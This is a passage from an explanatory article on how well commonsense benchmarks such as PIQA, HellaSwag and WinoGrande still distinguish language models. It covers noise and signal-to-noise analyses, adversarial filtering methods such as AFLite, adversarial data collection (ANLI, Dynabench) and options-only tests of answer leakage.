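In Baidu's PIQA results, three of the four models score above the human score of 94.9% and one scores below it. Passing the human score would mean saturation only if the three higher scores were indistinguishable.

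The noise in PIQA scores does not depend on the human score. By Wang's rule of thumb, PIQA needs a gap of about one point to separate two models near 95%. It can therefore separate the best and worst of the four models in the row, which are 2.4 points apart, but not the middle two, at 95.0% and 95.2%. The top model leads those two by 0.8 to 1.0 points, which is borderline at best. PIQA is becoming less able to distinguish these models because their scores are converging, and this would happen just as fast if people had scored 90% or 99%.

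The human score depends on who took the test and how the researchers combined their answers, while the ceiling depends on the items, and on some tasks the two are far apart. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that a model can match the human baseline on an optimisation problem, such as speeding up a program, without saturating it, because a faster program is still possible. PIQA has much less room above its human score, at most five points.

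A model that reaches the ceiling of a commonsense test can still make commonsense mistakes. Epoch AI notes that some models have advised walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned, but adds that such failures seem to be getting harder to find.

### Where the benchmarks still separate models

Among small models, PIQA works much as it did in 2020. Apple's four OpenELM models, as LLM Reference lists them, all have zero-shot scores:

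| Model | Parameters | PIQA score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenELM-270M | 270 million | 69.8% |
| OpenELM-450M | 450 million | 72.3% |
| OpenELM-1.1B | 1.1 billion | 75.6% |
| OpenELM-3B | 3 billion | 78.2% |

At these scores, two models need to differ by about two points to be told apart, and every gap between successive models in the table is larger than that. The four models in the table rank in order of size on PIQA, but Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, is tied with the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2.

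In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio changes with scale. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last checkpoints (saved copies) of its training run, divided by the average of those scores.

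The columns below correspond to the four sizes of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For each size, the researchers measured noise across the last 30 checkpoints of the OLMo model and signal across at least eight base models trained with about as much computation. The table includes Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, for contrast.

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
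|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.77 | 23.94 | 17.81 | 8.20 |
| PIQA | 14.23 | 5.31 | 5.52 | 4.97 |
| WinoGrande | 14.12 | 7.35 | 7.68 | 6.60 |
| CommonsenseQA | 12.17 | 5.66 | 2.69 | 7.05 |
| Social IQa | 8.73 | 5.15 | 1.69 | 1.95 |
| Minerva MATH | 2.28 | 9.32 | 7.48 | 10.19 |

All five commonsense benchmarks have lower signal-to-noise ratios at 32B than at 1.5B, while the mathematics test becomes more useful as models grow. PIQA's ratio falls almost entirely because its signal drops from 0.058 to 0.015, while the noise barely changes. The ratios are rough because each depends on which models, about eight of them, fell into the group. That may be why CommonsenseQA's ratio drops at 13B and then recovers.

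PIQA's signal-to-noise ratio of 4.97 at 32B overstates how well it distinguishes models, because the noise term includes variation between checkpoints but not the sampling error from the choice of items. A signal of 0.015 means that the best and worst models are about 1.2 points apart, assuming an average score near 83%. The standard error from the choice of items is about 0.9 points, so PIQA can't reliably separate even those two models. For the group of smallest models, the same calculation gives a gap of more than four standard errors.

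Developers care about small models partly because they use them to plan large ones. Before spending millions of dollars on a training run, a developer may train several small models on different collections of text and choose the collection that gives the best scores. This works only if the collections rank in the same order when used to train larger models.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can be used to predict which training corpus will produce the better large model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 possible pairs of corpora for which the corpus that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model. Random guessing would get 50%. On the average of ten tests, including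 the five commonsense benchmarks, the results from 150-million-parameter models identified the better corpus about 80% of the time.

Decision accuracy varies widely between benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues calculated it for each benchmark with the same models, going from 150 million parameters to 1 billion, once using ordinary accuracy and once using bits per byte. Bits per byte measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The ARC school science questions are split into ARC-Easy and the harder ARC-Challenge.

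| Benchmark | Using accuracy | Using bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| Social IQa | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| WinoGrande | 49.7% | 75.0% |

When scored by ordinary accuracy, WinoGrande is no better than a coin toss at telling small models apart, because they do little better than guess on it. It only separates models whose scores fall somewhere between chance and the ceiling. PIQA starts to separate models at a smaller size.

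Bits per byte helps because accuracy ignores any improvement that doesn't change the model's choice. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of one in a million and the trick three in a million. If better training text doubles the correct solution's probability, the model still gets the item wrong, but its bits per byte improve. The measure ignores the wrong options, so it may reward familiarity with the subject more than the ability to spot the trick. That might explain why it doesn't help with PIQA, where both solutions use nearly the same words. The two columns also test different predictions, since one uses small models' accuracy to predict large models' accuracy and the other uses bits per byte to predict bits per byte. Magnusson and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting accuracy from likelihoods. For HellaSwag they got more than 80% of decisions right with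 0.01% of the large model's computation.

Magnusson and colleagues found that a checkpoint from partway through training predicts the better of two training corpora as accurately as a smaller, fully trained model that used the same amount of computation. A developer can therefore compare them before either training run ends.

Researchers can also use small models to predict a larger model's score. Heineman and colleagues used a series of them to predict the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to within 0.9 points on PIQA and 0.3 on HellaSwag, but their prediction for WinoGrande was off by 10 points. This does not make the tests suitable for today's strongest models. Magnusson and colleagues chose their ten tests to suit models of up to 1 billion parameters, and they say larger target models would need different tests.

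## Filtering items against the models of the day

Part of the gap between models and people in 2019 was deliberate. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA all used a language model to help choose their material, and kept what was hard for that model. This method, called adversarial filtering, was meant to remove artifacts, the unintended regularities in a dataset that reveal the correct answer. People who write thousands of wrong answers fall into habits, and a model that learns those habits can score well without learning the task.

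### SWAG and its machine-written endings

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method with 113,000 questions about video captions. Each item gives the start of a scene, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano on stage, and four possible endings. The real ending comes from the video's next caption. The wrong ones come from a language model, by this procedure:

1. The language model writes 1,023 different endings for each opening, and nine of them become its provisional wrong answers.
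2. The researchers split the openings at random and train a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. On the other 20%, they find the wrong endings that the classifier spots easily, and swap two per opening for unused endings that fool it better.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, with a new split and a new classifier each time, until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
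5. People check what is left.

SWAG's classifier combined four small networks that used only stylistic features, such as length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then saw each real ending alongside five machine-written ones, chose the best two and marked any gibberish. The real ending was in the top two for 73.7% of items, and the researchers kept those items.

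People scored 88% on the filtered items, and the best model scored 59%. Two months later, *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced Google's model of the same name, reported a score 27 points above that earlier model's. The survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) lists BERT at 86.3% and RoBERTa at 89.9%, which is just above the human score.

In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues attributed BERT's high accuracy on SWAG to the model that had written the wrong endings. They reran the filtering with BERT-Large as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's language model, an older type of network, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many endings they replaced. On endings from OpenAI's first GPT, it fell below 30%. A filter can only choose among the endings it is given, and BERT could recognize nearly all of SWAG's as machine-written, often even without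 the opening.

### HellaSwag's stronger writer and stronger filter

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. It kept some of the video captions and added how-to articles from the website WikiHow.

The length of the endings needed tuning. On the how-to articles, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, because a longer ending gives GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT can detect. People rely on those mistakes too. They at first chose correctly only 60% of the time on the video captions, whose endings average 13 tokens, but 93.5% of the time on two-sentence how-to endings, which average 41. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences for the articles. For the captions, they repeatedly replaced machine-written endings that workers found realistic, and human accuracy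 rose to 94%.

On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and every model scored below 50%. BERT-Large had the highest model score, 47.3%, even though it had been used to filter the items. GPT scored 41.7%, and the system that had scored 59% on SWAG scored 33.3%.

Zellers and colleagues also plotted accuracy against computing time. Extrapolating from the trend, they estimated that a model would need a billion GPU-hours of training, or over 100,000 years on one graphics processor, to match people on HellaSwag if algorithms and hardware did not improve. Both improved, and GPT-4 nearly matched people within four years.

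### How AFLite works

Swapping endings requires a model that can generate many wrong answers and a large classifier that is retrained in every round. Neither suited WinoGrande, whose items people wrote as complete sentences. Sakaguchi and colleagues devised AFLite, an algorithm that needs less computation and discards whole items instead of rewriting them.

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data, then throw that part away.
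2. Run each remaining item through the model once and store its representation, the list of numbers into which the model converts the text.
3. Train many linear classifiers to predict the correct option from the representation. Each one trains on a different random subset of the items. A linear classifier only computes a weighted sum of the numbers and compares it with a cut-off.
4. Let each classifier predict the items it did not train on. An item's predictability score is the share of these predictions that are correct.
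5. Discard the most predictable items and return to step 3. Stop when few items score above a set threshold, or when the dataset reaches its minimum size.

This invented example has six items, each with a blank to fill. The representation is simplified to a single number for tone. It is positive when the words after "because" match the sentence's attitude to the first noun, and negative when they match its attitude to the second.

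| Item | Answer | Tone | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia loved the soup but not the salad because the _ was delicious. | soup (first) | +8 | 3 of 3 |
| Tom chose the hotel over the hostel because the _ was clean. | hotel (first) | +6 | 3 of 3 |
| The blanket covered the whole sofa because the _ was wide. | blanket (first) | +1 | 1 of 3 |
| Ann enjoyed the film but hated the play because the _ was awful. | play (second) | −8 | 3 of 3 |
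| Sam trusted the plumber but not the roofer because the _ had lied. | roofer (second) | −4 | 3 of 3 |
| The rope didn't reach the boat because the _ was too far away. | boat (second) | +2 | 0 of 3 |

Each classifier trains on four items, two with each answer, and sets its cut-off halfway between the two average tones. It then predicts the answers to the two items left out. There are nine ways to choose those two, so each item is left out three times. When the soup and rope items are left out, the "first" items in training average 3.5 and the "second" items average −6, so the cut-off is −1.25. Soup (+8) and rope (+2) are both above the cut-off, so the classifier answers "first" for both, which is right for soup but wrong for rope.

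With a threshold of 75%, AFLite discards four items and keeps the blanket and rope items, where tone doesn't help the classifiers. With real data, the classifiers would then train again on the remaining items, because removing the strongest pattern may reveal a weaker one.

For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 validated items, then discarded those 6,000. They filtered the rest with a method called AFLite. In each round they trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 items each, then removed up to 500 items that the classifiers had predicted correctly at least 75% of the time when those items were held out of training. After more than 60 rounds, 12,282 items remained. AFLite removed some items whose tone gave away the answer, such as one in which a monkey loves the balls, ignores the blocks and finds one of them "exciting", a positive word that fits the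 toy he loves.

Measurements of RoBERTa's representations suggest that the filter worked. Sakaguchi and colleagues grouped the items by answer and measured how far apart the two groups lay, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the groups coincide. AFLite reduced the divergence from 2.53 to 0.12, while removing items at random reduced it only to 2.51.

For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues ran the same algorithm with BERT-Large, which they fine-tuned on 5,000 items.

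### Why the difficulty expires

AFLite removes items whose answers are easy to predict from one model's representations. A later model represents the remaining items differently, and their answers may be easy to predict from its representations.

Filtering items against one model can make a benchmark harder for that model than for models that share fewer of its weaknesses, as BERT's last place on PIQA shows. BERT-Large has nearly three times as many parameters as the first GPT and usually beat it on other benchmarks, but it scored 2.4 points lower on PIQA's test items and 3.8 lower on the development items, much as Bisk and colleagues had expected.

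HellaSwag tried to estimate how its test would hold up as models improved. It filtered a set of how-to endings with BERT-Base and then tested BERT-Large, which has three times the parameters. BERT-Large scored 63%, against about 41% when it was itself the filter. The paper presents this as reassuring because 63% is far from solving the task, but one step up in size within the same model family was enough to recover more than 20 points.

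HellaSwag's wrong endings have also become easier to reject because of how they were made. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that a model far weaker than today's wrote them, and that the filtering targeted models of BERT's type, which are built to read text rather than write it. In one item, a bearded man is about to shave, and a wrong ending "leads into another man playing another person's flute". The first GPT produced such text because it assigned it a reasonably high probability. A much better text predictor will usually assign it a low one, which is enough to reject the ending under cloze scoring. Grammatical errors in the wrong endings lower their probability further.

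WinoGrande has no machine-written text and has kept distinguishing models for longer. *WinoWhat* (2025) collects scores from developers that range from 66.6% for Pythia 12B, a small open model, to 87.5% for GPT-4. Even so, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2% on the leaderboard "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning".

### Does filtering distort the ranking?

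A benchmark filtered with one model may rank models wrongly if the filtering hurts that model most. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each model as the filter on four datasets, including Social IQa, and ranked all 18 on every filtered set. Almost every model fell several places on the set it had filtered, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter.

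Some of that instability is ordinary noise. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. With scores this close together, a handful of items can reorder the models. On the two commonsense sets, Social IQa and Cosmos QA, most models stayed far above chance and stronger ones still tended to rank higher. Filtering does penalize the model used as the filter, but that model can still come out ahead if its lead is large enough. BERT-Large was the filter for HellaSwag and still came first, and RoBERTa was the filter for WinoGrande and still beat BERT by 14 points.

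Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that filtering rewards models for being different from the filter model rather than better. In an invented example, the filter model misses 200 items in a pool of 1,000, and those 200 become the test. Model A misses 150 items in the pool, all of them on the test. Model B misses 200 items in the pool, but only 40 of them are on the test. A is better on the whole pool, with 85% to B's 80%, but it scores only 25% on the test, while B scores 80%.

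AFLite is less extreme than this example because it removes predictable items instead of keeping only the model's errors, but it creates a similar incentive.

### Does it remove good items?

An item can be predictable because it contains a shortcut, or because the model can solve it and its representation encodes the answer. AFLite doesn't distinguish between these cases. Bowman and Dahl warn that a filter may therefore remove every item that tests certain skills, which the task needs but the filter model already has. A later model that lacked one of those skills would lose no points for it.

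*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest defence of AFLite, but its results include evidence both for and against the method. Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Accuracy on SNLI | Before filtering | After filtering |
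|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, shown only the second sentence | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa lost 30 points and people lost about 10, so the filter mostly removed items that helped the model's score more than people's. But if it had removed only shortcuts, people should have lost almost nothing. Le Bras and colleagues concede that it may also have removed genuinely easy items.

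Faulty items may account for some of the drop in human accuracy. Phang and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on the items left after filtering, and less still as the filter got stronger. These items could be hard, ambiguous or mislabeled. Filtering would almost automatically raise the share of mislabeled items, because it keeps items that models get wrong, and a model that answers a mislabeled item sensibly is marked wrong. If 20 of 1,000 items have wrong labels, and a filter keeps 250 items including all 20, the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 8%, and a model that answers every item correctly would score 92% instead of 98%.

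The order of the steps matters. In HellaSwag, people checked the endings after filtering, whereas in WinoGrande and PIQA they checked the items first and AFLite filtered them last. The damage in those two can't be enormous, because people still agreed with about 94% of WinoGrande's labels and 95% of PIQA's afterwards. But a few percent of the items could still be faulty, and a few percent is most of the gap between the best models and a perfect score.

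AFLite also broke up many of WinoGrande's sentence pairs by removing one sentence and keeping the other. Workers had written each pair so that a small change of wording flips the answer. A model that prefers one of the two nouns gets exactly one sentence in an intact pair right, so the preference doesn't raise its score above chance. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining items have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly more than half.

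WinoGrande's training results also suggest that the discarded items had some value. RoBERTa scored at chance when trained on the 9,248 filtered training items alone. When trained on 10,234 items from the unfiltered training set, about three-quarters of which AFLite had rejected, it scored 74.7% on the filtered test. RoBERTa evidently learned something from the rejected items that also worked on the items AFLite kept. That could be real knowledge or a shortcut that the filter missed.

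The best evidence for AFLite comes from tests on other data. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately on all 550,000 SNLI training items, on 182,000 that survived a milder filter, and on 182,000 chosen at random. They tested each version on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that label one sentence as following from another because the two share words.

| Type of HANS item | All 550,000 | Filtered 182,000 | Random 182,000 |
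|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different order | 88.4% | 94.1% | 56.6% |
| Second sentence is a run of words from the first | 28.2% | 46.3% | 19.6% |
| Second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first | 21.7% | 38.5% | 13.8% |

A model trained on the third of the data that AFLite selected did better than one trained on all of it. The advantage was smaller on other tests, and on a few, training on the full dataset worked slightly better. These results show that filtering produces good training data, but Phang and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence on whether the remaining items rank models correctly.

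Two findings support filtering test items. RoBERTa lost 13.7 points on SNLI items filtered with a much weaker, older model, so at least some of the difficulty carries over to models other than the one used for filtering. A 2021 analysis by Vania and colleagues also found that HellaSwag still separated strong models well two years after its release.

Every setting of the filter involves a trade-off. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that removing too little inevitably leaves shortcuts in the data, while removing too much discards meaningful signal. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which would spread the penalty across those models but would not stop contentious items from accumulating.

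### ANLI and Dynabench

Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually, and proposed then building another dataset that would be hard for the models that had solved it. ANLI and Dynabench made this routine by having people write new items to fool a live model.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected ANLI, which uses the same task as SNLI, in three rounds. A worker sees a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and writes a sentence for which that answer is correct but which the model will misjudge. The worker sees the model's prediction at once and may try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people check each sentence that fools the model, and a third breaks ties. Only confirmed errors go into the test set. The researchers then train a stronger model, partly on the new data, and start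 the next round against it.

Unlike AFLite, this method lets workers look for weaknesses that no existing item covers. People also confirm every test item after the model has failed on it, so mislabeled items are less likely to accumulate.

BERT-Large was the opponent in round 1, and groups of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3. Guessing gives 33%.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
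| BERT, no ANLI training | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, no ANLI training | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT, trained on all rounds | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet, trained on all rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

BERT scores zero on round 1 because that round consists of its own errors. The other rows also show that models are at a disadvantage on rounds written against them. RoBERTa beats XLNet, a model from the same year, by six points on the round written against BERT, but trails XLNet on both rounds written against RoBERTa.

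The models also became harder to fool. Confirmed errors fell from 18% of attempts in round 1 to about 8% in round 2, and the average time to produce one rose from 199 to 355 seconds. In round 3, which used more varied passages, the share was 8.6%.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into an open web platform, starting with four tasks: ANLI's task, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The best models at the time still scored only around 50% on ANLI's second and third rounds, and GPT-3, given a few examples, scored barely above chance. Phang and colleagues found that the largest DeBERTa models had begun to score above chance on both rounds without any ANLI training, while most other models had not. For the fourth round, Dynabench used two models with different designs as opponents, so that the items would depend less on one model's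 weaknesses.

A test that keeps changing makes old and new scores hard to compare. Kiela and colleagues answer that machine translation has long used a new test set each year, and recommend scoring models on all rounds, not just the latest. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that runs uploaded models on the platform, which lets researchers score old models on new rounds. Cost is a harder objection to answer. An ANLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, against $0.50 for SNLI, and the price rises as models get harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues call the extra spending a bet that such items will stay useful for longer. They also accept that nobody can write items against models that don't exist yet.

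The items have a mixed record as training data. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a broad range of ordinary ones.

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to common sense through a game in which players earned points for yes-or-no questions that misled a rival AI. People scored 94.1% on the resulting 14,343 questions. Models orders of magnitude larger than the one in the game still scored well below that, so at least in 2022 the questions remained difficult for models other than the one the players were trying to beat.

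## Choosing the right answer without the question

Adversarial filtering removes clues that one particular model can use. An options-only test is a simpler check for leftover clues, and it works with any model. The evaluator gives the model the answer options without the question and scores its choices as usual. If every item needed its question, the model would score no better than chance, which is 50% on PIQA and 25% on HellaSwag.

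The test works with cloze scoring, where each option is scored alone instead of as a continuation of the question, and with generation scoring, where the prompt lists only the options. A variant replaces the question with filler such as "Lorem ipsum dolor", which carries no information but keeps the input's usual layout.

The options-only test checks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Nobody can judge how a HellaSwag scene is likely to continue without knowing what happened first, so a high score on the endings alone suggests that part of the ordinary score comes from some other skill. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only about half come with an argument for their validity.

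### HellaSwag without its questions

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough options-only study of HellaSwag in *What the HellaSwag?*, which they have since revised. They tested ten models, eight with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and two with 32 billion, on the 10,042 development items. They deleted the scene and its title and kept the four endings. In the video-caption items, each ending also kept the opening of its own sentence, such as "He". They used cloze scoring for all ten models and also tested the two large ones with generation scoring.

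Five of the 12 runs show the range:

| Model and scoring | With the question | Without it | Same answer both times | Same wrong answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, cloze | 45% | 37% | 71% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cloze | 62% | 47% | 69% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, cloze | 84% | 62% | 71% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, generation | 92% | 70% | 70% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 32B, generation | 86% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

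Models gave the same answer to 68% of HellaSwag items on average when the question was removed, and results were similar when filler text replaced it. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question doesn't decide the answer in about 68% of cases, and that HellaSwag therefore can't accurately measure commonsense reasoning.

The 68% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with perfect common sense that could guess 60% of the answers from the endings alone would give the same answers to those items with and without the question, even though it understood every question. Qwen's generation run is close to this. Without the question it missed about 30% of the items, and with the question it got most of those right, gaining 25 points and losing 3. Pythia is a better example of the problem because it chose the same wrong ending both times on 39% of items. Any information it used from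 the question wasn't enough to change its mistake.

The scores in the third column are harder to dismiss, because all of them are well above 25%. The models also succeed on many of the same items. On half of the items, at least five of the ten models were right without the question, and on about 18%, all ten were. If their successes were unrelated, all ten would be right on fewer than one item in a thousand. The endings of those 1,800 or so items must contain something that even a model with a billion parameters can detect. Such items are unlikely to help separate strong models.

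Length is one possible clue. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the correct ending was longest and 59% when a wrong ending was longest. The models' average log-probability per token tends to rise with length, so length normalisation doesn't fully remove the advantage of longer endings.

### Faults in HellaSwag's items

Badly written wrong endings are another likely clue, since the first GPT wrote them and people wrote the correct ones. For the revised version of their paper, Chizhov and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for faults in every development item. For an earlier version, they used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different instructions.

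| Fault | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors in at least one wrong ending | 39.4% | 68.6% |
| At least one wrong ending that is implausible or nonsensical in itself | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| Several correct endings | 21.1% | 8.0% |

The two models differ widely on language errors and on multiple correct answers. Two people then annotated 100 of the items, which gives some idea of how reliable Gemini's figures are.

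Gemini's figure for language errors seems reasonably reliable. Gemini agreed with the two annotators on 72% and 69% of items, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

On implausible endings, the two annotators agreed on only 40% of items, which is worse than chance given how often each used the label. Gemini agreed with one of them 79% of the time and with the other 47%. The 85.1% figure therefore depends heavily on what counts as implausible. Gemini's instructions limited the label to endings that are incoherent or garbled regardless of the question. Even so, one garbled ending doesn't reveal the answer, because three other endings remain.

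The annotators hardly ever listed the same alternative correct endings as each other or as Gemini, so the 8.0% is uncertain too. Strong models' scores offer a rough check. If 21.1% of the items had a second ending as good as the labeled one, a perfect model would get about half of those items wrong and score at most 89%. GPT-4 scored 95.3%, so either Claude found too many ties or GPT-4 could identify the labeled ending by something other than its meaning. With 8.0%, the limit would be 96%, which fits the observed scores better.

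An earlier estimate, made in 2023 by the data-labelling company Surge AI, is much lower. The company's workers checked 300 random development items and found errors in 107 (36%). They counted an item as faulty if another ending was at least as good as the labeled one, or if they could rule out a wrong ending without reading the scene. Gemini's 85.1% is for something close to the second criterion alone. Sampling error accounts for only about five points either way, so most of the difference must come from the judges' standards.

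One of Surge AI's examples has both faults. Men are playing lacrosse in a large green field, and the ending labeled correct has them running "side to side of the ield" and trying to score. An ending labeled wrong, in which they run around a field playing lacrosse, fits at least as well and has no typo. Another has them "watching int lacrosse playing", which a reader can reject without reading the scene.

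These faults can raise or lower scores, so a HellaSwag score partly reflects how a model handles bad English. Chizhov and colleagues found that models did slightly better than usual on items with language errors in the wrong endings, and worse on items with faults in the question or the correct ending. Under cloze scoring, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 84% overall but 59% on items whose correct ending was incoherent, though Gemini put few items in that category.

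The harshest criticism of HellaSwag comes from *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The audit used language models to check each item against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. Every sampled HellaSwag item broke at least two rules, which educators would consider unacceptable. But one of the rules forbids options that complete an unfinished sentence, and many HellaSwag items use that format by design. The count of broken rules therefore includes both real defects and deliberate departures from school exam conventions.

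### PIQA and the other benchmarks without their questions

PIQA's wrong solutions don't have the same weakness, because the same person wrote both solutions to each item, so one might expect an options-only test to find much less. Chizhov and colleagues checked this with BenCheck, their tool for examining other commonsense benchmarks, using Google's Gemma 3 12B. The last column below is calculated from their scores by subtracting the chance level from both and dividing the second by the first.

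| Benchmark | With the question | Without it | Share of above-chance accuracy that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 74% |
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 73% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | none |
| Global PIQA (English) | 84.6% | 79.7% | 86% |

Gemma 3 12B keeps about three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy on PIQA when it sees only the candidate answers and not the goal. PIQA does no better than HellaSwag by this measure, even though its annotators wrote the wrong answers carefully.

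The figure for Global PIQA looks even worse, but it comes from only 100 items. With so few items, a score near 80% has a standard error of four points, so the 4.9-point drop could be noise. The true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 100%, so Global PIQA may be better or worse than PIQA in this respect.

WinoGrande comes out best, but the model scored only 58.9% with the question, barely better than guessing, so its score could not fall much when the question was removed. Google's larger Gemma 3 27B scored 78.8% with five examples in the prompt, so the setups evidently differ.

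In 2022, Li and colleagues ran an options-only baseline with DeepMind's Gopher, using cloze scoring and no examples. The results are too old to be a guide to today's best models, but their stronger WinoGrande score adds to the evidence on that benchmark, and they also cover Social IQa.

| Gopher 280B (2022) | With the question | Without it | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 80.5% | 73.2% | 76% |
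| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 57.0% | 59% |
| Social IQa | 50.2% | 36.3% | 18% |
| WinoGrande | 71.1% | 50.8% | 4% |

For WinoGrande, Li and colleagues scored the text from the blank onwards. In one item, someone got lost when either the GPS or the map "got turned off". The GPS is the obvious choice even without the item's first sentence, because a paper map can't be turned off. But across the whole test, Gopher scored within a point of chance. WinoGrande's paired sentences and AFLite both work against preferences for one noun over the other, and on this evidence they succeeded.

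Li and colleagues also tested five smaller models from the same family. On PIQA, the smallest, with 44 million parameters, scored 62.6% with the goal and 60.2% without it. A model with about 7 billion parameters scored 77.4% and 70.0%. At every size, removing the goal left between 73% and 81% of the model's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the improvement from larger models also appeared without the goal.

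From 7 billion to 280 billion parameters, the PIQA score with the goal shown rose by three points, but the benefit of seeing the goal stayed at about seven points. The larger model still scored higher, but its lead came from judging the solutions on their own. On WinoGrande, the benefit of seeing the question rose from 12 to 20 points over the same range. Li and colleagues recommend judging commonsense reasoning by this benefit rather than by the raw score.

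### Shortcuts and real knowledge

Their recommendation assumes that success without the question comes from surface cues, but it can also come from physical knowledge. In PIQA's egg item, anyone who understands suction can tell, without being told the goal, that steady pushing on the bottle won't lift the yolk. PIQA is meant to test this kind of knowledge, so it would be odd to call it a shortcut.

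The egg item still doesn't test the link between the goal and the solution. An item tests that link only if both solutions make sense on their own. Suppose the options are to put a loaf in the freezer or leave it on the counter. The freezer is right if the goal is to keep the bread for a month, and the counter is right if the goal is to make sandwiches in an hour. If a test included both goals, a model that always chose the same option would score 50%. Rejecting physically impossible solutions is a useful skill, but a model with only that skill may give workable advice that doesn't help with the task.

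Models can also guess the missing question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) had 12 language models answer three exam-style benchmarks without seeing the questions. None of the three is a commonsense test from PIQA's generation. They also read 180 explanations from three of the models on ARC's school science questions. Some explanations relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed a question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer.

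A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, though these explanations passed three standard checks. The finding also applies less well to cloze scoring, where the model can't use the whole set of options to reconstruct the question. Even then, a long ending may reveal a good deal about its scene.

The *BenchMarker* audit tries to separate the two kinds of success. Three strong models answer each item without the question and guess what the question was. The audit counts a shortcut only if their majority answer is right and the inferred question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rule reduced the share of suspicious items from 83% to 6%. On HellaSwag, 31% of items remained suspicious, as did 23% on Social IQa.

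Those two figures still overestimate the number of faulty items because they include lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random and never inferred the right question would choose correctly on 25% of HellaSwag's items, and the audit would count all of those items as shortcuts. On Social IQa, which has three options, the figure would be 33%.

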